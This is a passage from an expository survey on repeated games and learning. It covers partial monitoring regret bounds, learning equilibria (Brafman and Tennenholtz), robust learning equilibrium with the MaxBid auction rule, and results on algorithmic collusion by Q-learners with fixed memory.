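One line of work represents each outcome as a vector $\ell$ and assumes that an action's loss and the signal it produces are both linear functions of $\ell$. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proved that the four classes reappear when the vector stays fixed and the signals contain random noise. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) let an opponent choose a new vector for every round, with all the vectors fixed in advance.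 They obtain regret bounds of order $T^{1/2}$ for locally observable games and $T^{2/3}$ for globally observable ones, assuming that there are finitely many actions and that the set of possible vectors contains a ball around zero.

In one of their examples, the signal is a weighted average of the chosen action's cost and the average cost of all actions. If the chosen action's cost has a weight of only 1%, the signals from two actions differ by 1% of the difference between their costs. Multiplying by 100 recovers the full difference, so the game is locally observable and regret grows like $T^{1/2}$. The growth rate is the same however faint the signal is. Di Gennaro and colleagues' bounds account for the faintness with a factor that measures how closely the signals match the costs.

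In the other line of work, player 1 receives some information before each decision, such as the text of the email. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares player 1 with someone who knows the true probabilities of the outcomes for every text. Its efficient algorithms also achieve $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{2/3}$. An opponent may choose the texts, but the outcomes must be random given the text. Player 1 also needs a family of models that contains the true probabilities and a regression method that learns to predict the signals well.

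In one application by Balagopalan and colleagues, a service answers questions with a weak language model and can pass them on to a strong one. A weak answer is free, but a wrong one costs the service, say, 5, and the service never learns that it was wrong. The strong model costs 1 per question, and its answer, which they assume is correct, reveals whether the weak one was right. The service should use the strong model whenever the weak one has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The game is easy because using the strong model, which provides the information, is sometimes the best action anyway.

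### Regret against opponents who react

All these comparisons hold player 2's moves fixed. That is harmless if player 2 chose them in advance, since player 1 cannot then change them. As Hartline notes, the classical model assumes that an action affects only the current payoff. That assumption is usually false in a repeated game between players who watch each other.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how misleading regret can then be. Each time player 1 cooperates, their total regret rises by 2 if the opponent cooperated and by 1 if the opponent defected. Two players who use grim trigger and cooperate forever each earn 3 per stage, yet each has an average regret of 2. Player 1's average regret can vanish only if the share of stages at which they cooperate tends to zero. Two players with vanishing regret therefore average only 1 each, compared with 3 under grim trigger.

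Player 2 can also exploit knowledge of how player 1 learns. Hartline reports that when player 1's regret vanishes, player 2 can sometimes earn more by varying their play than by committing forever to any one mixed action and letting player 1 learn the best response. Player 2 cannot do this if player 1's swap regret vanishes. Swap regret measures what player 1 could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for example by playing bottom whenever they played top. Mannor and colleagues' 2011 paper extends this measure to players who see only signals, by comparing mixtures according to their worst payoff for each flag. But swap regret, like ordinary regret, treats player 2's moves as fixed, so in the prisoner's dilemma it rises every time player 1 cooperates.

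## From 2002: learning algorithms that are in equilibrium with each other

A player who knows how an opponent learns can sometimes exploit it. Suppose two players in the game of chicken use fictitious play and both start by yielding. They always choose the same action, yielding together at about two thirds of the stages and crashing at the rest, and each averages 4. If player 1 dares at every stage instead, player 2's algorithm soon predicts this and yields. Player 1 then earns 7, and so has a good reason to abandon fictitious play.

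In 2002 Brafman and Tennenholtz asked whether players would want to use a given learning algorithm, whereas most research on learning in games had studied where players end up if they all use it. They had in mind software agents whose designers each choose an algorithm for their own agent and have no reason to choose the same one. They therefore treated the algorithm as a strategy and required the players' algorithms to be in equilibrium with each other.

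### One pair of algorithms for a whole class of games

The players do not know which game they are playing, only that it belongs to some class. Let $U_i(M, \pi, \rho, T)$ be player $i$'s expected average payoff over the first $T$ stages of game $M$ when player 1 uses algorithm $\pi$ and player 2 uses $\rho$. The long-run payoff is

$$U_i(M, \pi, \rho) = \liminf_{T \to \infty} U_i(M, \pi, \rho, T) .$$

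The pair $(\pi, \rho)$ is a learning equilibrium if, for every game $M$ in the class and all alternative algorithms $\pi'$ and $\rho'$,

$$U_1(M, \pi', \rho) \le U_1(M, \pi, \rho) \quad\text{and}\quad U_2(M, \pi, \rho') \le U_2(M, \pi, \rho) .$$

The definition involves no probabilities over the games, so a deviation that raises the deviator's payoff in a single game breaks the equilibrium, even if it lowers it in all the others.

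The lower limit also allows algorithms that take extremely long to learn or to punish. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore limited the time to a number of stages that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, with $1/\varepsilon$ and with the inverse of a small permitted probability of failure. In an efficient learning equilibrium, each player must within that time average at least as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, up to a small error $\varepsilon$. Within the same limit, a deviation must stop gaining a player more than $\varepsilon$ per stage.

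### Explore, compute, punish

Such algorithms exist if each player sees the other's action and payoff after every stage. Suppose both players have $k$ actions. They first play every pair of actions once, in a fixed order, which takes $k^2$ stages. Both then know the payoff table. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it forever. Even if this equilibrium is mixed, they need no statistical tests, because neither can gain by departing from it.

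A player may refuse to explore, however, and the other must then punish without knowing the payoff table. Suppose player 2 refuses, and all payoffs lie between 0 and $R$. Player 1 assumes that player 2 gets 0 from every pair of actions the two have not yet played. Player 1 then uses the mixture of actions that would keep player 2's payoff lowest if this were true, and corrects their version of the table whenever a new pair is played.

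For example, let player 2's true payoffs be as follows:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 4 | 1 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0 | 3 |

Player 2 can keep an entry hidden only by giving up its payoff. Suppose the players have seen only the left column. Player 1 then always plays bottom, since both payoffs in that row appear to be 0. Player 2 can earn something only by playing right, which pays 3 once and reveals that entry. Player 1 responds by playing top with probability 3/7, which would hold player 2 to 12/7 if the last unseen entry were 0. Player 2 can beat 12/7 only by playing right, which soon reveals the last entry. From then on player 1 mixes equally, and player 2 averages at most 2, the minmax level.

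The general argument is short. Player 1's assumed table never gives player 2 more than the true one does, so by that table the chosen mixture holds player 2 to the minmax level $v_2$ or less. The table is wrong only when a new pair occurs, which happens at most $k^2$ times and each time gives player 2 at most $R$ extra. Player 2's expected average over $T$ stages of punishment is therefore at most

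$$v_2 + \frac{k^2 R}{T} .$$

With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 0.01 after 10,000 stages. Baños's strategy, which also works when the table is unknown, needs far more stages because the player using it never sees the opponent's actions.

A stage-game equilibrium can be a poor target, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so Brafman and Tennenholtz also considered algorithms that aim for the highest total payoff and let the players pay each other. Suppose the best pair of actions gives 10 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, and each could secure 3 alone. If player 1 pays player 2 5 at every stage, both earn 5, and the threat of punishment deters them from deviating. The approach extends to games that move between states, provided the players know how long the average payoff from the best joint strategy takes to settle.

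### Pretending to be in another game

The punishment requires player 1 to see what player 2 earns. Brafman and Tennenholtz call monitoring "imperfect" if players see each other's actions and their own payoffs but not each other's payoffs. In the terms of earlier sections, this is still perfect monitoring, with unknown payoffs.

They proved that an efficient learning equilibrium need not exist in this case. Their proof uses two games, $G_1$ and $G_2$, which differ only in player 2's payoffs:

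| | $G_1$: left | $G_1$: right | $G_2$: left | $G_2$: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In $G_1$, right is always better for player 2, and player 1's best response is bottom, so the only equilibrium has payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 500 for player 2. In $G_2$, left is always better for player 2, and player 1's best response is top, so the only equilibrium has payoffs of 6 for player 1 and 9 for player 2.

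Suppose the class had an efficient learning equilibrium. In $G_1$, player 2 must average close to 500, so the players must choose (bottom, right) at nearly every stage. In $G_2$, player 1 must average close to 6, so the players must choose (top, left) at nearly every stage, which gives player 2 an average of about 9.

Suppose the game is $G_2$, but player 2 behaves exactly as their algorithm would in $G_1$. Player 2 can do this because they see both actions and can look up what they would have earned in $G_1$. Player 1 sees the same actions and payoffs as in $G_1$, and so ends up playing bottom against right. By deviating, player 2 earns 10 instead of 9, while player 1 gets 1 instead of 6, so the two algorithms are not in equilibrium.

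The contradiction depends on the payoffs that the definition requires. Without that requirement, these two games do have a learning equilibrium. Player 1 always plays bottom, and player 2 learns from their first payoff which game is being played. In $G_1$, player 2 then plays right forever. In $G_2$, player 2 plays left as long as player 1 plays bottom, but switches to right forever if player 1 ever plays top. Players 1 and 2 get 1 and 500 in $G_1$, and 5 and 11 in $G_2$. Player 2 cannot do better against bottom in either game, and in $G_2$ player 1 would gain 1 once by playing top and then earn at most 1 per stage. These strategies fail the efficiency requirement only because player 1 gets 5 rather than 6 in $G_2$, although the players' total there is higher than in the stage-game equilibrium.

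### Classes of games without this problem

In a common-interest game, both players always receive the same payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz found an efficient learning equilibrium for these games even if players see only their own payoffs and not each other's actions. Both players choose at random for a fixed number of stages. Each then finds the stage where they first received their highest payoff and repeats the action they took then. Because their payoffs are the same, both pick the same stage and reproduce the best pair of actions they have found. With ten actions each, about 920 random stages give a 99% chance of trying all 100 pairs.

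It also helps if a two-player game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and player 2's payoff from $(i, j)$ equals player 1's payoff from $(j, i)$. Each player can therefore learn the other's payoffs from their own. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed in 2005 that these games have efficient learning equilibria in which the players do as well as in the best Nash equilibrium, even though neither sees the other's payoffs.

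With more players, the punishers may need to randomise together. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007) point out in *Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games* that the 2005 result extends to symmetric games with more players only if every group has a private channel for coordinating its actions. They found a class of games that needs no such channel. Each player chooses one of several resources, such as roads, and the cost of using a resource rises or stays the same as more players choose it. Players see everyone's choices but only their own cost, and they know an upper limit on costs.

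Suppose three commuters choose between three roads. The short road takes 20 minutes with one driver, 40 with two and 60 with three, and the other two roads always take 50. In equilibrium two drivers take the short road and one takes another, for a total of 130 minutes. The total is lowest, at 120, when only one driver takes the short road. After exploring all the costs in a fixed order, the commuters take turns being the only driver on the short road, so each averages 40 minutes.

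If one of them breaks the pattern, the other two both take the short road every day, which is an equilibrium for two drivers. The deviator then needs at least 50 minutes. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that this kind of punishment always works. When the others play an equilibrium of the game without the deviator, the deviator's best response completes an equilibrium of the full game, in which no player has a higher cost than the deviator. That cost is at least the average cost in the best arrangement. The punishers play fixed actions, so they don't need to coordinate a lottery.

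A deviator may also try to stop the others from learning the costs. Suppose an honest commuter wants to know how long the short road takes with two drivers. She takes that road, and the other honest commuter tosses a coin to choose between it and another road. Whatever the deviator does, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the other two drivers joins her. The honest players can therefore learn nearly all the costs quickly, and the algorithm is designed so that any costs they miss do not weaken the punishment.

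In a congestion game, a player may use several resources at once, like a driver whose route consists of several roads. Tennenholtz and Zohar (2009) proved in *Learning equilibria in repeated congestion games* that learning equilibria with efficient outcomes exist when all players have the same routes available.

### Recovering from mistakes

These equilibria deter deliberate deviations, but a player may also deviate by accident. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi and colleagues require the algorithms to remain in equilibrium after any finite spell of mistakes. Suppose all players play arbitrarily for the first $T$ stages and then follow their algorithms, which take the whole history into account. The algorithms form a robust learning equilibrium if the resulting strategies are a learning equilibrium for every $T$ and every way of playing the first $T$ stages. The condition resembles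 Selten's perfect equilibrium, which also constrains play after unexpected histories.

The game with actions a, b and n from the first section shows what can go wrong. Here are the payoffs in full, with the row player's first. Each player sees only their own payoff, and only the column player knows whether the game is A or B.

| | A: a | A: b | A: n | B: a | B: b | B: n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
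| **a** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 1, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **n** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both games contain a prisoner's dilemma, but b is the cooperative action in A and a is the cooperative action in B. The action n is a punishment. Let both players start with a and then alternate between b and a, as long as their payoffs alternate between 1 and 5. If a player's payoffs break this pattern, that player plays n forever.

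In both games each player averages 3. If either player deviates, the pattern in the other's payoffs breaks, which triggers the punishment. The deviator then gets at most 1 per stage in A and nothing in B. These strategies are therefore a learning equilibrium.

Suppose both players choose n by mistake at the first stage. Both receive 0, so both play n forever and earn nothing. In game A, the row player could earn 1 per stage by playing b against n. The row player does not know that the game is A, but a learning equilibrium fails if a player can gain by deviating in even one possible game, so the equilibrium is not robust.

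A temporary punishment would fix this, as in the proofs of the perfect folk theorem. Suppose after any departure both players choose n for two stages and then start again with a. In this game both players always notice a departure at the same time, so they restart together, and a mistake interrupts cooperation for only a few stages. Someone who cheats whenever cooperation resumes earns at best 1, 6, 1 and 1, an average of 2.25 instead of 3.

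### Bidding against a known maximum

Ashlagi and colleagues apply the idea to the repeated auction from the first section, in which bidders learn only the top bid and how many of them made it. Bidder $i$ values the item at $v_i$, a whole number from 1 to $m$, and does not know the others' values.

If everyone knew the values, the auction would have an equilibrium in which bidders bid 1 less than their value, except that a bidder who alone has the highest value bids the second-highest value. With values of 7 and 5, the bids are 5 and 4. Shlomit Hon-Snir, Monderer and Aner Sela had earlier found learning rules that lead bidders to this equilibrium, but had not examined whether a bidder would gain by abandoning them.

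The rule that Ashlagi and colleagues study is called MaxBid. At stage $t$, the bidder looks back over the last $\phi(t)$ stages for the highest bid that a rival must have made. If the bidder lost or tied at some stage, the announced top bid came from a rival. If the bidder won alone, they learn only that the rivals bid less. Let $r_i(t)$ be the highest rival bid found in this way, or 1 if there is none. Everyone starts with a bid of 1, and bidders with a value of 1 stay there. The others bid

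$$x_i(t) = \begin{cases} \min\{r_i(t) + 1,\; v_i - 1\} & \text{if } r_i(t) > 1, \\ \min\{\max(x_i(t-1) - 1,\; 2),\; v_i - 1\} & \text{if } r_i(t) = 1. \end{cases}$$

A bidder thus tries to beat the highest rival bid they remember, but always keeps a profit of at least 1. A bidder who remembers no rival bid above 1 lowers their own bid step by step.

With values of 7 and 5, the bids develop as follows if both remember everything:

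| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Bidder 2** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bidders tie until bidder 2 reaches the limit of 4. From stage 5 on, bidder 1 wins every round and earns 2, as in the equilibrium with known values. Bidder 1 never learns that bidder 2's value is 5 and only needs to remember the tie at 4.

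### How much to remember

If bidder 1 remembers only the previous stage, bidder 2 can do better by bidding 1, 1, 3 over and over again:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Bidder 2** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

After losing to a bid of 3, bidder 1 bids 4, then forgets the loss and bids lower again. Bidder 2 wins every third round with a profit of 2, and so averages 2/3 per round instead of 0. Bidder 1's average also rises, from 2 to 7/3, and both gains come out of the seller's revenue.

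A longer fixed memory makes this less frequent but doesn't prevent it. If bidder 1 remembers the last $L$ stages, bidder 2 can win with a bid of 3 once every $L + 2$ stages. With a memory of 100 stages, this still yields an average of about 0.02. The memory must grow without bound to remove the gain from the long-run average.

But bidders who never forget anything cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose the values are 7 and 3, and at the first stage bidder 1 bids 2 while bidder 2 bids 5 by mistake. From then on bidder 2 follows the rule and never bids more than 2. Bidder 1 still remembers the 5 and bids 6 forever, earning 1 per stage, when a bid of 3 would also win every time and earn 4.

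MaxBid is a robust learning equilibrium if $\phi(t)$ and the stage where the memory begins, $t - \phi(t)$, both grow without bound and $t - \phi(t)$ never decreases. Remembering the most recent half of the past satisfies these conditions. In the last example, bidder 1 forgets the mistaken bid by stage 3 and lowers their bid from 6 to 2 by stage 6. The two bidders tie at 2, and bidder 1 goes back up to 3.

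With this memory, the bids never settle completely. Bidder 1 forgets the tie at stage 6, bids 2 again at stage 13, ties again and returns to 3. It next tries 2 at stage 27, and each later interval between tries is about twice as long as the one before. The share of stages spent on these tries therefore tends to zero, and the long-run average stays at 4.

The same kind of forgetting protects bidders from faulty signals. Suppose the auctioneer may announce wrong numbers, but only up to some stage that nobody knows in advance. Ashlagi and colleagues model this by including the faulty monitoring device in the unknown state of the game, so each possible payoff table has a separate state for every pattern of errors that eventually stops. The algorithms must be in equilibrium in all these states. MaxBid meets this requirement under the same two conditions on memory, because the bidders eventually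 forget every false announcement. The result does not cover errors that continue forever, even if they are rare.

### Where the proof uses the lower limit

To show that nobody gains by abandoning MaxBid, Ashlagi and colleagues divide time into blocks, each as long as the memory at its start. Under MaxBid, a bidder $i$ whose value is below someone else's has a long-run payoff of 0. Suppose $i$ deviates and earns a positive payoff at some stage. A rival with a higher value then sees a bid worth beating, raises their own, and does not lower it again within the block, because the memory reaches back to the block's start. Each profitable stage for $i$ requires a higher bid than the last, so a block contains at most $m$ such stages, and $i$'s total profit in it is therefore at most $m^2$.

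A similar argument covers bidders with the highest value. If $U_i$ is the long-run payoff under MaxBid, a deviator earns at most $m^2$ more than $U_i$ per stage would give over a block. Let $T_s$ be the end of the $s$-th block and $A_T$ the deviator's average after $T$ stages. Then, apart from a constant that has no effect in the limit,

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} A_T \;\le\; \liminf_{s \to \infty} A_{T_s} \;\le\; \liminf_{s \to \infty} \left( U_i + \frac{s\, m^2}{T_s} \right) = U_i .$$

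The proof uses the liminf in the first inequality. The lower limit of all the averages cannot exceed the lower limit of those at the ends of blocks, so only those at the ends matter. The last step holds because the blocks grow without bound, so $s/T_s$ tends to 0.

The liminf only shortens the proof here, whereas in Lehrer's lower equilibria it hides large gains at some horizons. A deviator also gains at most $m^2$ in extra profit in any part of a block, so averages taken mid-block obey nearly the same bound, and the upper limit gives the same result. With ten possible values and a memory of half the past, about 31 blocks cover the first million stages, and a deviator can gain at most about 0.003 per stage over that time. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore consider their auction result applicable to impatient bidders too.

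### Learners with a fixed memory

Widely used learning algorithms can store only a limited number of situations, so their memory cannot grow like MaxBid's. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study what such algorithms can learn if every player uses one. They were motivated by the concern that pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers.

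One of these algorithms is Q-learning. A player with a recall of $\ell$ stages keeps a table with an entry $Q(h, a)$ for every recent history $h$ of up to $\ell$ stages and every action $a$. The entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking $a$ now and the apparently best actions later. If the player receives payoff $r$ and the recent history becomes $h'$, the new entry is

$$Q(h, a) + \gamma_t \Big( r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(h', a') - Q(h, a) \Big),$$

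where $\delta$ is the discount factor and the step size $\gamma_t$ shrinks over time. The player usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random.

In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring and a recall of two stages, suppose both players defect if exactly one of them defected at either of the last two stages, and otherwise cooperate. A player who defects once earns 5, 1, 1 and then 3 again, instead of 3 throughout. With $\delta = 0.9$, the correct entries after mutual cooperation are 30 for cooperating and 28.58 for defecting. Learners whose initial entries are each within 0.7 of the correct ones still cooperate, and further experience tends to confirm this choice.

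Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a general version for strict equilibria, in which every deviation causes a definite loss. If independent Q-learners start close enough to such an equilibrium and take small enough steps, they keep preferring the equilibrium's actions forever, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

They also study learners that gradually shift probability towards strategies with higher estimated payoffs, including standard gradient ascent. These learners similarly converge to equilibrium behaviour, but only after histories that play can reach. Their responses after other histories may remain wrong because they are never tested.

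Under perfect monitoring, these learners can reach almost as wide a range of payoffs as in the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough and the recall is long enough for the payoffs in question, they can come as close as desired to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others can hold them to without randomising. The restriction on randomising follows from strictness, because a player randomises only when indifferent. It leaves the prisoner's dilemma almost unaffected but excludes the coin game entirely, because each player can secure 1 there against any fixed side, and two payoffs that add up to 0 cannot both be more than 1.

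With private signals, the theorem covers much less. It shows that the learners can settle on a profile if each player's strategy is strictly better than every other strategy with the same recall. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues do not determine which payoffs such profiles give, so there is no folk theorem for this case. Many equilibria with private signals require players to keep refining their beliefs about what the others have seen, which a player who forgets everything older than $\ell$ stages cannot do. Others, such as those of Hörner and Olszewski, rely on indifference and so are not strict.

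These results require discounting. Under the long-run average, a player in the prisoner's dilemma who defects once and then accepts two stages of punishment still averages 3. Cooperating and defecting would therefore have the same long-run value after every history, so no equilibrium of this kind would be strict, and small errors in the estimates could lead a player to choose either action.

The theorem also describes only what happens near an equilibrium. It shows that learners who already nearly cooperate are likely to continue, but so are learners who nearly always defect. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is an inherent feature of such learning, but how often it occurs depends on how likely the learners are to get close to a collusive equilibrium. They leave that question to future work.

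These algorithms also do not form a learning equilibrium. The strategies they settle on are in equilibrium, but the proof assumes that all players keep using the same kind of algorithm. A player who knows that the others are Q-learners might earn more by steering what they learn, just as the driver who always dares earns more against fictitious play.
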